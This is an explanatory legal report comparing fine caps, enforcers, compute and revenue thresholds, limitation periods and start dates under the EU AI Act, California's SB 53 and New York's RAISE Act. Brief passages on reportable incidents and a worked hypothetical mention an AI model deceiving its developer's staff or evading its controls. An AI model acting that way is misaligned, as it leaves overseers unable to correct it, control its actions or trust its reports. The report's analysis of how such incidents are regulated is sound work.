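# Penalties, enforcers and start dates in the EU, California and New York frontier AI laws

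## The three laws and the companies they cover

The European Union, California and New York have each passed a frontier AI law, which puts safety and transparency duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models. The EU can fine a model provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover (total sales revenue), while the two states can seek at most 1 to 3 million dollars per violation. The largest developers earn billions, so the smaller penalties may not change what they do. Whether a penalty deters a company also depends on whether the law covers that company. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which John Bailey compares with the other two state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank AEI.

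### The AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of the three. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, it applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market or whose AI produces output used there. Much of the Act covers particular uses of AI, such as employment and law enforcement. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Some of these are systemic-risk models, which carry extra safety duties because their capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises the providers of all these models. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), in force since 27 July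 2026, postponed other parts of the Act but did not change the 3 percent fine.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is much narrower. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing an earlier attempt by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It took effect on 1 January 2026, the date the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) gave at the signing. The legislature's findings, included in AGORA's copy of the enacted text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), state that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. SB 53 made that voluntary practice mandatory. It has no licensing scheme and no safety test that a model must pass before release.

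Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts that she had already agreed changes with the legislature and objected in a memorandum that the Act imposed broad obligations without enough specificity. On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced the whole text with one close to California's. It adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York still requires faster incident reports than California. Unlike California, it also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office inside the New York Department of Financial Services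 (DFS) and to pay a share of that office's costs. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Which companies and models fall under them

All three laws classify models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in operations (single additions or multiplications). The EU threshold for systemic-risk models is 10^25 operations (ten trillion trillion), and the California and New York thresholds are ten times higher, at 10^26.

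The EU's legal test, set out in the European Commission's *Article 51*, is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that a model above 10^25 does. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider can contest this presumption by showing from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The Act has no revenue test here, and the fine also covers breaches of the lighter duties that apply to every general-purpose model, so a small provider whose models never come near 10^25 can still be fined.

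California and New York use a fixed threshold. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training in which the model learns from rewards). Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

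That last distinction matters because in both states the main penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up with little revenue that used investors' money to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have to publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents, but neither state's attorney general could seek the million-dollar penalty from it.

Neither state lets an official designate a model below the threshold as covered. California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

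Developers mostly keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons, so any list of covered companies involves some guessing. The obvious candidates are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* names as the best-resourced frontier developers. All five probably meet the revenue threshold, especially Google and Meta, whose AI labs are counted together with the rest of the group. It is harder to establish whether each has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates about 1.3 × 10^27 operations for what is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That would be thirteen times the state threshold, but it is a guess, not a disclosed figure. Some of the guessing should end in 2027, when the DFS office has to publish a list of the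 large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements.

Even for a company on that list, the state duties attach only to its frontier models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, the states' threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, the figure includes reinforcement learning, so the states' inclusive way of counting would not put those models over the threshold. Another commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, to exceed it. If they do, Anthropic is a large frontier developer, but most of its 2026 models carry no reporting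 duties in either state. Any of them that used more than 10^25 operations would still come under the EU's presumption.

Anthropic wants the gap closed. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53 and has proposed 10^25 instead since June 2026, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. He also said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside regulation. This gap is a more basic problem for deterrence than the size of the penalty caps, because a developer faces no penalty over a model that the law does not cover.

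### Which breaches can lead to a penalty

California and New York can penalize a large frontier developer for four violations: failing to publish or submit a required document, making a false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own safety framework.

The framework is the centre of both laws. It is a public document in which the company explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The statutes define that as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Only certain kinds of incident count:

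- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does if so, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The company chooses its own commitments under each heading, and breaking one is a violation. A weak commitment is probably allowed as long as the document covers every required topic, so a cautious legal department has some reason to write vaguely.

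A large developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. It must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. The ban on false statements covers a company's public statements about catastrophic risk and about its compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

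Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. An incident generally qualifies only if someone has died or been injured, or if a catastrophic risk has come about. The exception is when a model, outside a test, deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A theft of model weights that hurts nobody does not qualify.

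In the EU, every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, maintain a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* sets out. The duties for systemic-risk models go further than anything in the state laws. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a copy of the provision, the provider has to:

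- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

The duty to mitigate matters most because the Commission could find a company in breach for doing too little about a risk, even if the company had kept every promise it made. Providers can rely on an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Those that follow neither the code nor a European standard must show that their own methods are adequate. The Commission can separately fine a provider for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request.

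### Administrative fines and civil penalties

The EU sanction is an administrative fine, which the European Commission can impose without a court's prior approval. *Article 101* requires the Commission to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings, lets it respond and then sets the amount in a decision. The provider can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

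California and New York use civil penalties, which are sums a company pays to the state for breaking a law, without a criminal conviction. Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can recover a penalty, and only by bringing a civil action. New York's attorney general also has to sue, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the text of the amended law, rules out lawsuits by private parties under the Act. The attorney general has to prove the violation, and the amount then depends on the violation's severity, up to the cap.

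In Europe, a company goes to court to overturn a fine already imposed, whereas California and New York have to go to court before they can impose any penalty. With penalties capped at $1 million, a hard-fought case could well cost the state a sizeable part of what it stood to recover.

New York also has one small administrative penalty. If a large frontier developer operates without a current disclosure statement, or does not correct false information in it, the DFS office can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. A full year in violation would come to $365,000, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs.

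The table shows when each penalty becomes available. In the EU, this was a year after the duties on model providers began to apply, according to the European Commission.

| Law | Penalty cap | Enforcer | Penalties available from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose AI models | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, by its own decision | 2 August 2026 |
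| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general, in court | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general, in court | 1 January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act, disclosure statements | $1,000 a day | DFS office, after a hearing | 1 January 2027 |

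## When duties begin and when they can be enforced

A company can owe a duty for months before anyone can punish it for a breach. The dates that matter are the law's entry into force, the start of its duties, the start of enforcement powers, and any later deadline for models already on the market. California and New York each start duties and penalties on the same day. The EU spread its dates over three years, and even specialist reporters mix them up. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* gave 2 August 2025 as the day the Act came into force. The Act had already been in force for a year, and the duties on model providers began that day.

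| Law | Signed or in force | Duties start | Penalties available from | Deadline for older models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose AI models | In force 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027, for models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | None |

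### The EU's staggered dates

The AI Act applies from 2 August 2026 by default, with exceptions listed in the amended text of *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The chapters on general-purpose models and penalties applied from 2 August 2025, except for Article 101, which contains the fines for model providers. Article 101 has the default start date, as do the Commission's powers to demand information, evaluate models and order changes, which are in a different chapter.

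For a year, providers had binding duties that nobody could enforce. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them during that year. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission also promised to treat companies that had signed the code of practice as acting in good faith, even if they had not yet carried out every commitment in it. From 2 August 2025, however, the Commission could already designate a model as posing systemic risk and rule on a provider's argument that its model posed no such risk.

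A provider's first duty can begin long before a model's release. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 training operations, or of knowing that it will. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission asks providers to estimate the total before pre-training, the long first training run that builds a model's general abilities. Companies that were already training or planning such a model on 2 August 2025, for release after that date, had until 16 August to notify the Commission.

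Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have a separate deadline. Their providers must "take the necessary steps" to comply by 2 August 2027, according to the provision quoted in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. That could mean that the steps have to begin earlier. But the European Commission (2025) says in an FAQ that the Act will apply to these models from 2 August 2027. On that reading, a provider that has done nothing so far about an old model cannot be fined over it until then.

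The European Commission's broad definition of a model makes this transition more generous. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, before and after release, and the 2027 deadline covers the model's whole lifecycle. If a company first sold a model in spring 2025 and has since improved it with several rounds of reinforcement learning, a version released in late 2026 would apparently still have until August 2027 to comply, even if it were far more capable than the original. This matters more for developers that improve existing models through further training than for those that start afresh. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, which could take a narrower view of what counts as the same model.

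Even in 2027, the Commission does not require the provider of an old model to retrain it or make it unlearn data if that is impossible, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must disclose and justify such gaps in its copyright policy and its summary of the training data.

The Digital Omnibus changed none of these dates. The EU published it on 24 July 2026 as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), nine days before the Commission's powers began, so the timing invited confusion. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists what it did move or add:

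- The duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in employment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.
- The duties for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules moved to 2 August 2028.
- New bans on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material began on 2 December 2026.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video, and that were on the market before 2 August 2026, had until 2 December 2026 to mark the output as artificial.

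The law firm Wilson Sonsini confirmed in WSGR Data Advisor that the Omnibus did not change the August 2026 enforcement powers. The 2027 deadline for older models also appears unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July.

### California and New York

SB 53 gave companies about three months between signature and the start of their duties, with no grace period after that, so California's attorney general could have sued over a missing safety framework in the first week of January 2026. From 1 January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, must publish an annual summary of them without naming companies, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports.

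Duties under New York's RAISE Act begin on 1 January 2027, just over a year after the act was first signed, unless the federal effort to block state AI laws succeeds first. As of December 2026, no company has any duties under the act. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a large frontier developer must file its disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. Read literally, this requires a company with a model already in use there on 1 January to have filed by that day. DFS will produce annual reports from January 2028.

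The start date also depends on each company's revenue. The revenue test is based on the previous calendar year, so a developer that first passes $500 million in 2026 faces the states' main penalties only from 1 January 2027.

Neither California nor New York has a special deadline for older models, and neither needs one, because several duties apply to the company as a whole. A developer's framework must cover all its frontier models, including those released before the law took effect, and the developer must report critical safety incidents involving any of them. The developer owes a transparency report only when it releases a model, so a model released before the law took effect needs none unless the developer deploys a substantially modified version.

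California and New York are stricter than the EU about model updates. An improved version of an old model can keep its 2027 deadline in the EU but still need a new report in California. The developer has some control over whether a new report is needed, because it describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

### Four models under the three laws

A hypothetical large frontier developer releases four models, in June 2025, October 2025, March 2026 and February 2027. It trains each in a separate pre-training run of more than 10^26 operations and offers all four in the EU, California and New York.

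| Released | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 | Framework and incident duties from 1 January 2026, no transparency report | Framework and incident duties from 1 January 2027, no transparency report |
| October 2025 | Full duties at release, fines from 2 August 2026 | Same as the June 2025 model | Same as the June 2025 model |
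| March 2026 | Full duties at release, fines from 2 August 2026 | Transparency report due at release, with penalties already available | Same as the June 2025 model |
| February 2027 | Full duties at release, with fines already available | Transparency report due at release, with penalties already available | Transparency report due at release, with penalties already available |

From February to August 2027, the company's newest model will be subject to every EU duty. Customers may still be using its oldest model, but the Commission will not be able to enforce any EU duties for that model during this period.

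The dates can determine which authorities must be told about an incident. Suppose that in mid-December 2026 the June 2025 model deceives the company's own staff, outside any test, in a way that qualifies as a critical safety incident. If the company realises this at once, it has 15 days to report to California and no duty to report to New York. If it does not realise this until 5 January 2027, New York's 72-hour deadline probably applies, because it runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. In either case, the company would not have to report to the AI Office, because the model's EU duties would still be months away. It would have to do so if the October 2025 model had done the same thing and the event also met the EU's separate definition of a serious incident.

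For the February 2027 model, the company's first possible breach of EU law comes well before release. The company probably knew during 2026 that training would pass 10^25 operations, which started the two-week period for notifying the Commission. If that period ended after 2 August 2026, the Commission could already fine the company for missing the deadline.

### Fines for the year before August 2026

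It is harder to say whether the Commission can fine the company for notifying it late about the October 2025 model. The company was training the model on 2 August 2025, so it had until 16 August to notify the Commission. If it did so only on 1 December, the breach had been over for eight months when the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

The wording of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission a fair case for fining a provider over a failure to notify that occurred before August 2026. The exception in the start-date provision covers only the article on fines, so the duty to notify was binding law in August 2025. The Commission also said in its guidelines that the lack of enforcement in the first year did not cast doubt on the duties. Article 101 allows a fine where a provider "infringed the relevant provisions", without requiring that the infringement came after August 2026.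 The duty to notify is probably one of those provisions, according to an enforcement overview by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Supporters of this reading can also point to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for fines. It gives the Commission a limit of five years from the day of the conduct and makes no exception for conduct before August 2026. This argument is weaker, because a time limit only restricts an existing power. Counted back from August 2026, the five years would also reach August 2021, before the AI Act existed.

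The argument against a fine is that Article 101 did not yet apply when the company missed its deadline. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one applicable at the time of the offence, and the Court of Justice has applied the ban on retroactive penalties to competition fines. On this view, the applicable fine in 2025 was zero. The Commission could reply that the EU published Article 101 in 2024, so every provider knew the maximum fine in advance. But the Future of Life Institute's overview describes the first year as an adjustment period for providers, which fits poorly with allowing the Commission to fine them later for breaches during that year.

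The Commission has not said directly whether it can later fine providers for breaches during the first year. In the guidelines it wrote that it "cannot take any enforcement actions" in that year, which leaves open which breaches it may act on afterwards. It added that from 2 August 2026 it would use fines against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date", which suggests it had continuing breaches in mind. Agence Europe reported the Commission as saying that it could penalise only providers that break the rules "from 2 August 2026", but the date could refer to the penalty or the breach. The promise of good faith does not settle the question, because it covers commitments under the code of practice, which are separate from the duties in the Act. Still, any signatory facing a fine for the first year would surely cite it.

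The Commission probably cannot fine a breach that ended before 2 August 2026, though no court has ruled on this. If the company never published a summary of the training data for its October 2025 model, its breach continued past that date, and the Commission can fine it based only on the period since then. The Commission must consider the infringement's "duration" when it sets the amount, but it is unclear whether that includes the months before August.

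The other grounds for a fine do not raise this problem, because they depend on formal requests that the Commission had no power to make in the first year. They cover a provider that refuses a request for information, access or corrective measures, or answers one misleadingly.

If this reading is right, the expected penalty (the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size) for a short breach in the first year was close to zero, regardless of the 3 percent cap. A provider had a financial reason to comply by August 2026, but very little reason to comply much sooner.

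### How long the enforcers have

Regulation 2026/1755 took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's powers began, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It gives the Commission five years to act on a breach. That period runs from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct was continuing or repeated, from the day it stops, so it does not begin while a provider leaves a breach uncorrected.

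Any step the European Commission takes to investigate the conduct restarts the five-year limit. The regulation's examples are requesting information, requesting access to a model, inviting a structured dialogue and opening proceedings. The total period cannot exceed ten years, extended only by any time a Commission decision spends before the Court of Justice.

If a breach ends on 1 March 2027, the Commission can impose a fine until about 1 March 2032. If it requests information about the breach on 1 February 2032, the five-year period restarts and runs until 1 February 2037. Another request in 2036 would extend the deadline by only one month, because the ten-year limit ends on 1 March 2037.

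It is less clear whether the AI Office's informal contacts restart the period. The regulation lists structured dialogues among the actions that do, and the Commission's guidelines associate these with the later stages of formal proceedings. The technical compliance dialogues are more routine, and a provider could argue that they are not aimed at investigating any particular breach. It is also unclear whether the AI Office's first formal requests for information restart the period. The lawyer Mätzler dates these requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The question matters little for now, because the oldest possible breach was barely a year old by that date and a restart would have given the Commission only about one extra year.

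A separate five-year period applies to collecting a fine. It begins when the decision becomes final, restarts whenever the Commission or a member state acts to enforce payment, and pauses during any time the company is given to pay or while a court has suspended enforcement.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no limitation periods, so each state's general rules probably apply. California's Code of Civil Procedure gives the state one year to sue for a penalty created by statute, and New York's Civil Practice Law and Rules gives three years. No court has applied either rule to a frontier AI developer.

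One year is a short time to bring a case under this kind of law. If the company released its March 2026 model without a transparency report, California's attorney general might have to sue by March 2027, unless a court treated the missing report as a continuing violation. Anyone who looks at the company's website can see that breach, but a broken promise about internal security or pre-release testing could easily stay hidden for more than a year. The state would then depend on a court agreeing that the year starts only when the breach is discovered. In New York, a developer that redacts a published document has to keep the full version for five years, which is probably two years longer than the attorney general has to sue.

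## The EU fine of up to 3 percent of turnover

Article 101 of the AI Act caps the fine for a provider of a general-purpose AI model at 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a turnover of T euros:

cap = max(0.03 × T, €15 million)

The fine is capped at €15 million for companies with a turnover of up to €500 million. Above that, 3 percent of turnover exceeds €15 million, so the cap rises with turnover.

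A hypothetical company with a turnover of €120 million would face a cap of €15 million, because that is higher than 3 percent of its turnover (€3.6 million). A company with a turnover of €40 billion would face a cap of €1.2 billion. As a share of turnover, the smaller company's cap (12.5 percent) is about four times the larger company's (3 percent).

For AI systems, the finished products that people use, Article 99 caps fines on small and medium-sized companies at the lower of the two amounts instead of the higher. The Digital Omnibus extended most of that relief to "small mid-caps", which are slightly larger. Neither rule applies to fines under Article 101, which covers models. If Alder counts as a small mid-cap, it could be fined up to €3.6 million for most breaches over a chatbot and up to €15 million for a breach over a model.

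The European Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) is the best guide to how it would use Article 101. The DSA, the EU's law on online platforms, has similar rules on fines, with a cap of 6 percent. In *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the Commission fined the social network X €120 million. It took the "preceding" year to be the one before the decision, not the one before the breach. This raises the cap for fast-growing companies such as AI developers. If Birch had a turnover of €10 billion in the year before the breach and €40 billion in the year before the decision, its cap would be €1.2 billion instead of €300 million.

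The Commission also held that the DSA cap applies to each infringement separately. If it applied the Article 101 cap the same way, Birch could face up to €3.6 billion for three breaches in one decision. Article 101 is unclear on this, and a provider could argue that 3 percent limits the total fine.

### Grounds for a fine

The Commission can fine a model provider that intentionally or negligently:

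- breaches the Act's duties on model providers
- fails to comply with a formal request for documents or information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- fails to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested, which can go as far as withdrawing the model from the market
- denies the Commission access to a model that it wants to evaluate

All four grounds for a fine have the same cap, so a provider could in theory be fined as much for a misleading letter to the Commission as for a missing safeguard. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that a provider risks a fine simply for not carrying out a measure the Commission has requested. The Commission would not have to prove the original breach again, although the provider could still dispute whether the request was lawful.

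The code of practice is voluntary, and *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that every penalty comes from the Act itself. A signatory that skips an evaluation it promised in the code is therefore liable only if it has also breached one of the Act's duties, which it may well have done.

When a provider offers commitments during talks with the European Commission about a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding, but Article 101 does not list breaking them as a ground for a fine. The procedural regulation allows the Commission to reopen a closed case if the provider breaks them. To fine the provider, it would then have to prove the underlying breach or argue that a binding commitment amounts to a measure it requested.

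### Intent or negligence

X argued that the DSA's rules were vague and new, that no case law existed and that it had acted in good faith. The Commission replied that X "could not have been unaware" that it was breaking the rules, because it consisted of large entities with compliance experience that could ask for legal advice. It treated the law's newness as a reason for a lower fine but not as a defence. Every large AI developer also has compliance experience and access to legal advice, so the Commission would probably have little trouble showing negligence over a missing document or a late notification.

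Negligence is harder to show when the complaint is that a provider did too little about a risk. If nobody in the field had foreseen the danger, the provider can argue it took reasonable care. The Commission's case would be much stronger if the provider's own tests had revealed the problem before release.

A court can annul an entire fine if the authority skips this step. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Luxembourg's Administrative Court annulled a €746 million data protection fine against Amazon on 12 March 2026 because the national authority had not assessed intent or negligence and had not considered all the other corrective measures open to it. The court agreed that Amazon had broken the rules and sent the case back to the authority. Article 101 states the requirement explicitly, so the Commission is unlikely to overlook it.

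### How the Commission sets the amount

The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. Article 101 has no formula, starting amount or scale.

In its decision against X, the Commission set fines of €45 million for misleading "verified" badges, €35 million for a poor advertising database and €40 million for obstructing researchers. It considered X's roughly 100 million monthly users in the EU, the 27 months the breaches had lasted, the revenue X might have gained from them and the financial strength of the group behind it. It then gave a discount because the law X had breached was new. It did not show how these factors led to €45 million instead of, say, €90 million. It relied on competition rulings that allow it to explain a fine by listing the factors when there are no guidelines. Bloomberg's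 *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) described the total as lower than expected. The first fine under Article 101 will be just as hard to predict, and the provider will surely ask for the same discount.

The Commission must also take account of commitments that the provider made in a code of practice. Article 101 does not specify how much weight to give them or require that they reduce the fine. A provider that signed the code and mostly kept to it can expect some credit, but one that ignored the relevant commitment after signing is in a weaker position, because signing suggests that it knew what it should have done.

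If the provider appeals, the Court of Justice has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the fine. Judges usually check only whether a Commission decision is lawful, but here they can also set a different amount, so an appeal could leave the provider with a larger fine. The EU courts have the same power in competition cases and have very rarely used it to increase a fine, so the risk probably deters few appeals.

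### Whose turnover counts

Suppose Birch moves its AI work into a subsidiary, Birch Labs, which releases the model under its own name and has a turnover of €400 million. If only the subsidiary's sales count, 3 percent is €12 million, so the cap is the higher fixed amount of €15 million. If the whole group's sales count, the cap is €1.2 billion, eighty times as much.

Under settled EU competition law, authorities fine the "undertaking", an economic unit that can include several companies. If a parent owns all of a subsidiary, the courts presume that the parent exercises decisive influence over it, unless the parent proves otherwise. The authority can then fine the parent too and use the group's turnover for the cap. In its 2025 *ILVA* judgment, the Court of Justice confirmed that the concept of an undertaking also determines the maximum fine under data protection law.

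Article 101 does not use the word. It refers only to the turnover of "providers".

| Law | Turnover used for the cap | Does the whole group count? |
|---|---|---|
| Competition law | The undertaking's | Yes |
| Data protection law | The undertaking's | Yes |
| Digital Services Act | The provider's, with turnover defined through the undertaking | Yes according to the Commission, but X's parent company is contesting this |
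| AI Act, Article 99 | The undertaking's | Probably |
| AI Act, Article 101 | The provider's, with no definition of turnover | Unsettled |

The difference in wording between Articles 99 and 101 of the AI Act is awkward for the Commission. Article 99 uses the phrase "if the offender is an undertaking" for both its 7 percent cap (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*) and its 3 percent cap (Springlex, *Article 99 Penalties*). Article 101 omits the phrase, so a provider can argue that the legislature knew how to include the whole group and chose not to.

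In the X case the Commission treated two holding companies, the Irish subsidiary and Elon Musk personally as a single provider and made them jointly liable. It used the tools of competition law to reach the people and companies with decisive influence over the platform, according to *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026). The case is relevant to AI developers because one of the holding companies, X.AI Holdings, also owned the company behind xAI's models.

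But the Commission's reasoning is hard to apply to the AI Act. It relied on the DSA's lack of a definition of "provider" and on that law's definition of turnover, which points to the undertaking. The AI Act does not define turnover, but it does define a provider. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a provider as a "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name or trademark. The Omnibus further weakens the Commission's reasoning by referring to "providers forming part of the same undertaking", which suggests that a provider is one company within a group.

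The argument for counting the whole group's turnover is that the fine must be dissuasive. On the narrow reading, Birch could cut its cap from €1.2 billion to €15 million by choosing which of its companies releases the model. *ILVA* also supports considering the economic capacity of the whole undertaking when deciding whether a fine is dissuasive. The EU courts give a lot of weight to a law's purpose, but they also require the law to define penalties clearly in advance.

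A pending case may help settle whether the Commission can use group turnover under Article 101 of the AI Act. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) records that X.AI Holdings asked the EU's General Court on that date to annul the X decision. The company argues that "provider" does not mean every company and shareholder linked to the service, and that the Commission cannot apply competition law's group liability without a mandate from the legislature. If the court agrees, the Commission will struggle to use group turnover under the AI Act. If the Commission wins only because of the DSA's definition of turnover, the question will remain open.

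The Commission can sometimes avoid the problem by treating the parent as the provider. If Birch has its subsidiary develop the model and then releases it under the Birch trademark, Birch seems to meet the definition of a provider. That would not work if the subsidiary releases the model itself under its own brand. In that case the Court of Justice would probably still accept group turnover, but the provider's argument is good enough that the Commission cannot be sure of that outcome.

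### The 7, 3 and 1 percent caps

Article 101 of the AI Act caps the fine at 3 percent of turnover, however dangerous the model is. The 7 percent maximum that news reports often give applies only to prohibited practices involving AI systems, such as manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm.

| Breach | Cap | Cap for Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice involving an AI system | 7 percent or €35 million | €2.8 billion |
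| Other duties for AI systems | 3 percent or €15 million | €1.2 billion |
| False or misleading information to an authority about an AI system | 1 percent or €7.5 million | €400 million |
| Any ground in Article 101 | 3 percent or €15 million | €1.2 billion |

For a large company, the higher figure applies in every row. Under Article 101, a misleading answer about a model can cost Birch up to 3 percent of turnover, three times the 1 percent maximum for a misleading answer about a chatbot. The law firm Steptoe's *What Are the Risks in Case of Non-Compliance* (2024) also lists the 1 percent tier.

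A model developer can still be fined up to 7 percent of turnover over its own products. For example, the new ban on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images covers a system that foreseeably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. If Birch's image generator fits that description, the Commission can fine Birch up to €2.8 billion for the system, whatever it decides about the model.

### Article 75c and a company's own chatbot

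Article 75c, which the Digital Omnibus added to the Act, gives the Commission that power. Before the Omnibus, national authorities had a larger role in supervising AI systems. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for supervising most systems built on a model made by the same developer or another company in the same undertaking. It is also responsible for AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the model. The Act treats the AI Office as the Commission, so the same institution decides on both sets of fines.

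One of the two articles covers models and the other covers systems. A model is the trained component, while a system, such as a chatbot, is the product built around it, with its interface, instructions and filters.

| Who provides the chatbot | Penalty over the chatbot | Penalty over the model |
|---|---|---|
| Birch, using its own model | Commission, Article 75c | Commission, Article 101 |
| Another company in Birch's group | Commission, Article 75c | Commission, Article 101 |
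| An unrelated company using Birch's model | National authority, Article 99 | Commission, Article 101, against Birch |
| An unrelated company, as part of a very large platform | Commission, Article 75c | Commission, Article 101, against Birch |

National authorities still oversee some AI systems even when one company makes both the model and the system. These include AI in products with their own EU safety rules, AI for critical infrastructure, and certain systems used by police, border authorities, banks or courts.

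Article 75c uses the three tiers of fines from Article 99. It also allows periodic penalty payments, which accrue each day until a company obeys. The Commission can use these payments to make a company submit to an investigation or inspection, answer a formal demand for information, carry out corrective action, keep a binding commitment or comply with a decision finding that it broke the law.

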